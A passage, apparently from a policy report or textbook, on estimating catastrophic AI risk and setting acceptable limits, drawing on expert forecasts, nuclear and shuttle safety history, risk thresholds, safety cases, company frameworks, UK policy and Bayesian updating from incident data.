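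### Checks that a reader can make

The first thing to check in an advance estimate is whether each number came from a count, a test result, a calculation from physics or somebody's judgment. The total can't be much more reliable than its least reliable factor. If an analyst knows three factors to within 20 percent and the fourth to within a factor of ten, the total is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. In Halstead and Righetti's worm model, the damage per attack is based on two real worms, but the chance that anyone would want to launch another is a judgment, so a reader who doubts their total can start there.

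A median can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose three experts put a yearly risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is 3.7 percent. A reader who finds the three equally credible should use the mean to calculate expected harm, because expected harm is proportional to the probability. Close agreement can also mislead if the experts all read the same summary beforehand. People's own ranges are also an unreliable guide to how unsure they should be. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for 90 percent ranges on questions about AI, such as how the best system would rank in a programming contest. On that question, the ranges were so narrow that no possible answer fell within more than half of them.

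The estimators' track record matters if they earned it on similar questions, meaning a similar subject, a similar time horizon and events about as rare. Someone who predicts elections well hasn't shown skill at predicting once-in-a-century accidents.

The final question is what observation would prove the estimate wrong, and how soon it could do so. A year without a disaster is almost no evidence against a yearly risk of 1 percent. But an estimate built from steps implies intermediate results that analysts can check earlier. The baseline of the invented cyber scenario, for example, implies ten successful attacks a year, so an analyst who counts 40 knows that the model is wrong without waiting for a disaster.

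### What forecasters said in mid-2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

In one question, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25 percent chance that it will come by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 31 percent by 2035 and 15 percent by 2031. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack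 or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

Another question concerned a global catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered separately for a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

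| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the gap as roughly fivefold, which fits the last two columns, but for 2030 it is about twelvefold. Neither row is an overall forecast, which would also depend on how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two possible worlds, someone who gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance would put the risk by 2050 at 1.8 percent, and someone who gave it 60 percent would put it at 3.4 percent. For the rapid-progress world, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent.

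The answers to the two questions deserve different amounts of trust. Plane crashes and industrial accidents kill 50 people often enough that a forecaster can start from their frequency and estimate how much of the machinery AI will be running. No event in modern times has killed a tenth of humanity in five years, so forecasters have no such frequency to start from. The respondents' written reasons instead concern how societies would react. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt protective rules first, and nobody knows how often that happens.

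Some of the panel's other forecasts can soon be tested. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, respectively.

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on the exact wording of the question. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

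### The argument that such numbers are too weak for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only with past observations, a theory, or a personal record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

An estimate based on past observations needs a reference class, a set of earlier cases similar enough to serve as evidence. Car insurers can use millions of drivers as theirs. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

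A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. There is no comparable law for extrapolating from small AI failures to extinction.

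Advance estimates that rest on judgment differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent. A quarter of them said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

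A calculation by Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that a forecaster's record cannot, in practice, show whether their estimates of very rare dangers are right. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent and so greatly overstates one-in-a-million dangers. Detecting the difference would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

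Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about fairly likely events, so luck on those questions outweighs the difference between the forecasters on rare ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1 percent, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions concern events that rare, about 1,000 are enough. A tournament could include 1,000 questions about bridge collapses and bank failures but not 1,000 about human extinction, and skill at forecasting one might not carry over to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends mostly on the lack of a reference class.

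They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who find AI frightening are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They argue that governments owe an explanation to the people a restriction burdens, and that some forecasters' feeling that the risk is 3 percent isn't an adequate explanation. They recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one.

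Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander's defense of the practice. They also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay objected that this claim is hard to support if the risk is as hard to estimate as they argue.

Refusing to state a number doesn't avoid the judgment either. In the invented project with an irreversible loss of 200, starting at once is better only if the chance of danger is below about 5.3 percent, so an owner who starts at once is implicitly judging that it is. Disagreement among experts doesn't affect the decision if every credible estimate is on the same side of the threshold. If the estimates fall on both sides, forecasts can't settle the decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to look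 for a policy that works either way is sound.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

A different proposal, from Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) in *Dark Speculation*, deals with the scenarios missing from the list. They warn of what Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than the worst event on record. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They aim to move events out of the last group before they happen.

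In the method Carpenter and colleagues propose, an agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials in a borrowed laboratory and spreads traces through 20 New York subway cars. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimate the event's probability and cost. The agency uses their answers to revise its estimate for that type of risk, publishes the new estimate with the story, and writes another story. Carpenter and colleagues want the agency and the underwriters to stay independent so that the people who write the story don't also decide how likely it is.

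The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance program that asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. No such attack has happened. The exercise is good evidence that underwriters can estimate the cost of an unprecedented event, but it dealt mainly with losses. The probability is harder to estimate, and it is what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

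Vivid detail makes the probabilities even harder to estimate. A bomb at a particular corner at a particular hour has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters have to judge the probability of all the attacks that scenario represents, without counting any attack under two scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than observed history alone. The model assumes that the underwriters' estimates are informative. If they are not, a longer list of scenarios will still help people prepare, but adding up its probabilities won't produce a trustworthy total. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deep ambiguity would remain. They also expect the process to calm some fears, because a frightening idea may look much less likely once somebody has to write out each step.

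### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

Nuclear regulators also had trouble estimating the likelihood of unprecedented accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the early attempts. Experts polled in 1957 estimated that a major accident would happen about once in a million years of operating a reactor. In the 1960s, a contractor with very little operating data could say only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years. Another team combined judgment with failure data and got estimates between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

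The manufacturer General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. Outside experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A consultant, E. P. Epler, had allowed for a single fault that disables several backups together, as a manufacturing defect had done at a West German reactor. Five independent backups that each fail once in 1,000 tries would all fail together once in a quadrillion tries, but if a shared defect disables all five once in 10,000 tries, the whole system fails about once in 10,000 tries.

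In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to make a proper estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. His study, known as WASH-1400, combined fault trees and event trees to trace how failures of valves, pumps and people could damage the core. In May 1973, with little of that work done, Rasmussen offered a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health consequences. The draft of August 1974 put the overall probability of a core-melting accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. The two figures don't describe quite the same event, but Wellock says the second ended people's faith in "one in a million". Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared faults, not from the sudden large pipe break that regulators had designed for.

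Critics attacked the study when the final version appeared in 1975. Its summary compared the calculated risk of reactors with well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, as if both were equally certain. Harold Lewis, the physicist who led an official review, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the reviewers had no reason to think the risk was overstated or understated, but were sure the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an analysis from the industry's side, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error ranges 13 times too narrow. According to the campaign group WISE International, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced in 1979 that it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable.

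Two months later, on March 28, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let coolant escape for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the system was too full of water and cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody passed the lesson on to other operators.

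WASH-1400, a reactor safety study, estimated that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded from the study's figures that an accident like that one was to be expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. It also found that regulators had not systematically used the study when they reviewed designs.

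The accident supports the study's scenarios more than its overall estimate of meltdown risk. At one in 17,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core-melting accident in 400 reactor-years is 2.3 percent, so the Commission must have meant leaks of this kind, most of which would stop short of a meltdown. A later essay, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, points out that the study made a huge number of small predictions, which makes any single match less impressive. Still, small leaks and human error were among the main contributors to risk in the study's results, and both were central to the accident. A reactor owner could have used the study's ranking of causes as a reason to retrain operators, even without believing the overall estimate.

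### The space shuttle

NASA's managers made the other kind of mistake. They knew which parts were failing but greatly underestimated the chance of disaster. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated it, collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers said roughly one in 100, and management said one in 100,000. Feynman noted that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

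Asking where that number came from would have shown that it didn't deserve trust. Of nearly 2,900 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets, about one in 25 had failed, and each shuttle used two such rockets. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate of one rocket below one in 100, but probably not as low as one in 1,000.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. If the engineers' estimate of one in 100 per flight had been right, it would have been 39 percent. Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early years. NASA's reconstruction, made public in 2011, put the risk at about one in ten for early flights and one in 90 for the last ones. With a risk of one in ten, there was only about an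 8 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number flown before *Challenger* was lost.

Engineers had seen both fatal faults on earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, and insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the orbiter. Because those shuttles returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

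Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, because forecasters can build up a record on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* now provides such a record, scoring the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025. On the four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts had given 24.6 percent. For one of these outcomes, AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters had given a probability of only 2.3 percent.

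Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that anyone who uses extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. But the tournament supports their larger point, because how well people predicted the near future had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. The accuracy scores therefore can't be used to decide whose extinction estimates to believe.

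Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Leading human and AI forecasters had given that a 5 percent chance only a few months earlier, according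 to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

The size of the errors varied by benchmark. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, while the actual score was 40.7. The same survey's forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues use as an indicator in their cyber risk models. An analyst who used that forecast in the models would have underestimated the coming year's risk.

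Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So AI abilities can exceed forecasts even when their consequences do not. The forecasting record gives readers of the LEAP results a reason to put more weight on the rapid-progress row, but it doesn't show whether the 5 percent in that row is too high or too low.

Most of the misses in these comparisons were errors of timing, in which people expected the event later than it happened. The comparisons can't reveal events that nobody thought of, because they include only those that somebody thought to ask about.

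## Setting the acceptable level of risk

In the hypothetical cyber scenario, AI raised the expected harm from $10 million to $28 million a year. Somebody has to set a limit on acceptable harm, because the risk model can't show whether the extra $18 million is too much. The choice depends on how useful the AI system is otherwise, who bears the losses and what a safeguard would cost.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

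A developer can state its limit as an amount of risk (a risk threshold) or as a level of ability (a capability threshold). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold for cybercrime, under which a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold for cybercrime might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. This capability threshold doesn't account for how many criminals would use that ability or how well their victims could cope.

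Some laws also set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues think compute is useful only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure but loosely related to harm.

They recommend choosing the risk threshold first and using it to set the capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its AI model may add at most $10 million a year to the losses in the cyber scenario. Its analysts use the risk model to estimate the added losses at five levels of capability, with and without a safeguard that prevents three quarters of those losses.

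| Model's ability | Added loss per year without the safeguard | Added loss per year with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $1 million | $0.25 million |
| Level 2 | $4 million | $1 million |
| Level 3 | $9 million | $2.25 million |
| Level 4 | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Level 5 | $48 million | $12 million |

A model at level 4 exceeds the limit unless it has the safeguard, so level 4 becomes a capability threshold. A cautious company would set the threshold at level 3 instead, where the margin is only $1 million. At level 5 the safeguard is not enough, and the company would have to find a better one before release. Once the thresholds are set, the staff who test a new model only need to find its level.

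Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. The harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons can both be measured in deaths and dollars, so a company can hold them to the same standard. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, once a model is ready for release, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. If a company considers only whether an ability could cause a disaster, not how likely that is, it may restrict models that pose little danger.

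Most companies still rely on capability thresholds alone, mainly because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that these thresholds still contain an implicit judgment about how much risk to tolerate. A company that uses them also doesn't have to say how many deaths it would accept.

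Koessler and colleagues agree that risk estimates are unreliable, and for now they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them. Under their approach, an error in the risk model can still put the capability threshold in the wrong place, but outsiders can inspect the reasoning, and the company can move the threshold when conditions change. If the number of criminals doubled, a level 3 model would add $18 million a year instead of $9 million, and the company would need the safeguard one level earlier.

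### How other industries draw the line

In 1967 the British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer proposed drawing the limit of acceptable risk as a line on a graph. One axis showed how much radioactive iodine an accident would release, and the other how often such accidents might happen. Accidents below the line were acceptable, and the larger the release, the rarer it had to be. Many regulators now use a version with deaths in place of iodine, called an F/N curve after the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

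The Dutch nuclear industry's limit, as Koessler and colleagues report it, is

yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths ≤ 10⁻⁵ / N²

For 100 deaths, N is 10, so the limit is 10⁻⁷, or once in ten million years. Suppose an analyst estimates that a planned reactor would have an accident with 100 or more deaths once in a million years, which is ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the owner can make such accidents ten times rarer or reduce their size, for example by building farther from a town. The limit allows an accident with about 32 deaths once in a million years.

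The Dutch line falls more steeply than it would if it were based only on expected harm. At the limit, accidents with 10 deaths cause an average of one death every 10,000 years, while accidents with 1,000 deaths cause an average of one every million years. Dividing by N instead of N² would allow the same average number of deaths per year for accidents of every size.

Other industries define acceptable risk with one or two figures. Aviation uses a single figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator uses two figures for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public, which it treats as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

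For example, suppose 10,000 people live near a plant, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it. A filter that halves the risk would save one life every 20 years. If the regulator values a life at $10 million, the filter is worth $500,000 a year. The operator would have to install it if it cost $600,000 a year, but probably not if it cost $20 million a year. No fixed ratio defines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and critics say the rule is vague and encourages excessive caution.

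Limits also vary widely between industries and countries. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. One in a million is acceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while one in a billion is unacceptable under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, but anyone who did this for AI could justify almost any figure in that range.

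A few regulators have weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances.

Whoever sets a limit must also specify whether it applies to each risk separately or to all of them combined. US regulators once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI company applied a $10 million limit separately to each of nine cyber scenarios, it could add almost $90 million a year in expected losses without exceeding any of the limits.

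### Stricter limits for irreversible harm

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse. In the invented project with a possible loss of 200, starting at once has a positive expected value if the chance of danger is below 10 percent. But the owner can learn more by waiting, so starting at once is better than waiting only if that chance is below about 5.3 percent.

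Errors in the estimate are also harder to correct when the harm is irreversible. If a shop underestimates its wrongful refunds, it will soon see the mistake in its logs and can tighten the payment check. But a developer that has already published a model's weights can do little if it finds that it underestimated the model's danger.

A plain estimate of expected losses leaves out the value of waiting and the chance of error, and a stricter limit can account for them. If the analyst has already included them in the calculation, a stricter limit would count them twice.

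Strict limits on large accidents can also lead to more deaths overall by drawing money away from preventing smaller ones. At the Dutch limit, halving the risk of accidents with 10 deaths would save 100 times as many lives on average as halving the risk of accidents with 1,000 deaths. Spending the same money on the larger accidents makes sense only if they do damage beyond the deaths themselves, such as destroying a town's hospitals.

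For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, Raman and colleagues suggest a capability threshold well below human expert level, perhaps halfway to it. They would also set some limits without counting on safeguards, because users can remove them. They warn against judging each open release only by how much risk it adds compared with the previous one. If each release is allowed to add 20 percent, ten releases can multiply the risk by about six.

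### When the range straddles the limit

Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare an uncertain estimate with a limit. The developer can require either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit. If the interval includes the limit, they recommend testing with a larger sample.

The 2025 laboratory trial with novices shows how much it matters whether a risk limit applies to the mean estimate or to the upper end of the interval. Suppose a regulator had allowed AI models to raise the completion rate for the core tasks by at most 2 percentage points. The models would have met that limit on the mean, which was slightly negative, but not on the upper end, which was about 6 points. With the same success rates, the trial would have needed roughly 750 participants instead of 153 to bring the upper end below 2 points.

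Using the mean estimate is reasonable for frequent harms that the company can pay for, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out over many decisions. For an irreversible harm, the upper end of the range is the safer choice. But a larger sample can't narrow a range that comes from disagreement among experts. If an analyst's best estimate is one in a million a year and could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the upper end is one in 1,000. That exceeds a limit of one in 10,000, and no feasible study would change the result, so requiring the upper end to fall below the limit amounts to a ban.

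A risk limit can lead to responses between full approval and a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company exceeding a risk threshold could have to notify its board or a regulator, run deeper tests, or ask for permission to proceed. Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a model out of sensitive uses, such as healthcare and lending, while its risks there remain very uncertain.

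Any limit on estimated risk gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and a limit on the upper end of the estimated range also gives it a reason to make the range too narrow. Koessler and colleagues recommend using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps of the risk model, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total estimate.

### Safety cases

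In several industries, operators must present the comparison with the limit in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Koessler and colleagues see safety cases as a way for regulators to examine the reasoning behind a company's estimates.

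The refund shop's main claim might be that its agent will lose less than $20,000 a year on average. One of the smaller claims could be that the payment check misses no more than one over-limit request in 50. The shop's evidence is that the server blocked all 60 forced requests. To support the claim at 95 percent confidence, the shop would need about 150 such tests without a failure, by the rule of three. A reviewer can see this gap by reading the safety case, but not if the shop reports only its final estimate.

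A safety case can also give false comfort, because its writers usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, and that careful work would have exposed the danger. A reviewer of an AI model's safety case should therefore look for missing scenarios as well as weak evidence.

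### Risk tiers

Some frameworks set several limits, which divide risk into tiers with different safeguards. Under the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and developers may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so that the company plans for it in advance. A developer that finds tiers unsuitable for a particular risk can use other acceptance criteria. In either case it must leave a safety margin, and it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, so each company proposes its own and must justify it.

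*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common standard based on a meeting of experts at Oxford. It defines tiers by expected harm and calls for developers to classify a model repeatedly, from before its main training run until after release. In its example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5 percent chance is not, while for minor harm an 85 percent chance is acceptable but a 95 percent chance is not. It recommends using numbers where possible, scenarios where numbers are too uncertain, and capabilities alone only where scenarios don't work either. This is almost the reverse of the Code, which requires developers to use capabilities and makes risk estimates optional.

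They consider cybersecurity the best place to start quantifying risk, because there is a long record of attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. They find loss of control over AI much harder to quantify. Before training, a developer has to rely on a forecast to assign a model to a tier, so it would be wise to prepare the safeguards for one tier above the forecast.

Caputo and colleagues also point out that society bears the combined risk from all developers. If ten companies each release one model a year with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, every model could meet its own limit while the total risk is about one in 1,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues raise a related problem with measuring uplift. If a company may count its competitors' models as part of the baseline, each company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

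### What companies have promised

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that five of the companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published safety frameworks, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not. Thresholds in the published frameworks were "rarely quantitative", so the public could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The grades are matters of opinion, but anyone can check the finding about thresholds by reading the frameworks.

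A threshold can be quantitative without estimating risk. For example, a company could publish the test score at which a safeguard becomes mandatory, even if it has no confidence in estimates of deaths or financial losses. The institute goes further and recommends that Anthropic set thresholds that are both quantitative and tied to risk.

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in 2023 to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. According to the institute, the third version replaced the promise of a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could end up less safe. One of the institute's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers still gave Anthropic's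 framework the highest grade of the nine, a B−, for its detailed thresholds and provision for outside review of risk reports.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic may be right about the effect of one company stopping. But a limit that stops applying when competitors ignore theirs no longer caps the risk to the public, and if every company adopts one, the least careful developer determines how much risk they all accept.

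The reviewers also criticized how companies would enforce their limits. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no defined decision-maker, which the reviewers said makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding." OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a model had been in broad internal use for a period. Their results could inform the decision to release the model, but came too late to inform the decision to start using it internally.

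### Who should set the limit

AI companies currently set the limits on acceptable risk, mostly by default. They know their models best and can revise a limit within weeks. But they earn the profits from a release while other people bear much of the harm, so a limit that suits the company may be too loose for everyone else.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Governments also have intelligence about attackers that companies do not have. A regulator can apply one standard to all developers, so none would have to fear losing ground to a less careful competitor. But regulators depend on companies for information about their models and need considerable expertise to check the companies' estimates.

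Choosing a limit also involves judgments that no expert can settle, such as how much to spend to save a life and how to weigh future generations against people alive today. This is the argument for having legislatures set the limit, since they answer to the people who bear the risk. But legislatures move slowly, and a capability threshold written into a statute could be outdated within a year.

One solution is for the legislature to decide how much risk is acceptable and who must prove it, and for the regulator to turn that into numbers. Companies could then derive capability thresholds and defend them in safety cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a model for the regulator's step. In 1986 it adopted safety goals under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, or about one in two million a year. The public can debate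 whether 0.1 percent is too high without knowing how a reactor works.

*Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Others are that developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release, and that there are too few safeguards for irreversible release. The committee is particularly concerned about open-weight models and wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

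The committee says decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that anyone will act.

Twelve days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles to a committee of MPs: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He proposed that independent experts, possibly working inside the AI companies, check whether developers are managing risks effectively. None of the principles sets an acceptable level of risk, so the experts would still need a limit to check against. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham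 that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The experts would need a legal right to see such evidence.

A British limit would also have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has therefore asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

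## Updating the estimate with monitoring data

Before release, a company has to compare a model with its risk limit using an estimate made without data from public use. After release, an analyst has to decide how far the logs, complaints and incident reports should each move that estimate. The analyst can calculate this by hand using Bayes' theorem.

### Quiet years and a single disaster

Suppose an analyst thinks some catastrophe happens at a rate of about 1 percent a year but is very unsure. A convenient way to represent this belief is a gamma distribution, a curve over all positive rates with a shape *a* and a weight *b* in years. Its mean is a/b. With a shape of 0.5 and a weight of 50 years, the mean is 1 percent a year, and 90 percent of the probability lies between 0.004 and 3.8 percent.

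If catastrophes arrive independently at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing k of them in t years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λt). Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the prior:

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λ^k e^(−λt) = λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

The result is another gamma curve. The analyst only has to add the number of events to the shape and the number of years to the weight:

new mean = (a + k) / (b + t)

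after five quiet years: 0.5 / 55 = 0.91 percent

after five years with one catastrophe: 1.5 / 55 = 2.7 percent

One event nearly triples the estimate. Five years without an event lower it by only about a tenth, because the analyst had already given that outcome about a 95 percent chance.

The prior works like an earlier record of half a catastrophe in 50 years. Nobody observed that record, and other analysts may prefer a different one:

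| Shape and weight of the prior | Mean at the start | After five quiet years | After five years with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 5 years | 1% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 and 50 years | 1% | 0.91% | 2.7% |
| 5 and 500 years | 1% | 0.99% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 and 500 years | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.30% |

Three of these analysts start from the same 1 percent, but after the same event their estimates differ by a factor of nearly nine. A published estimate should include the weight, because it shows how much experience the analyst claims to have. If the acceptable limit is 2 percent a year, all four estimates are below it after five years without an event, so the choice of prior doesn't change the conclusion. After one event, two estimates are above the limit and two are below, so the analysts have to argue about their priors.

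### Adding near misses

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so an analyst can learn from them sooner. The usual method splits the rate in two:

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss escalates

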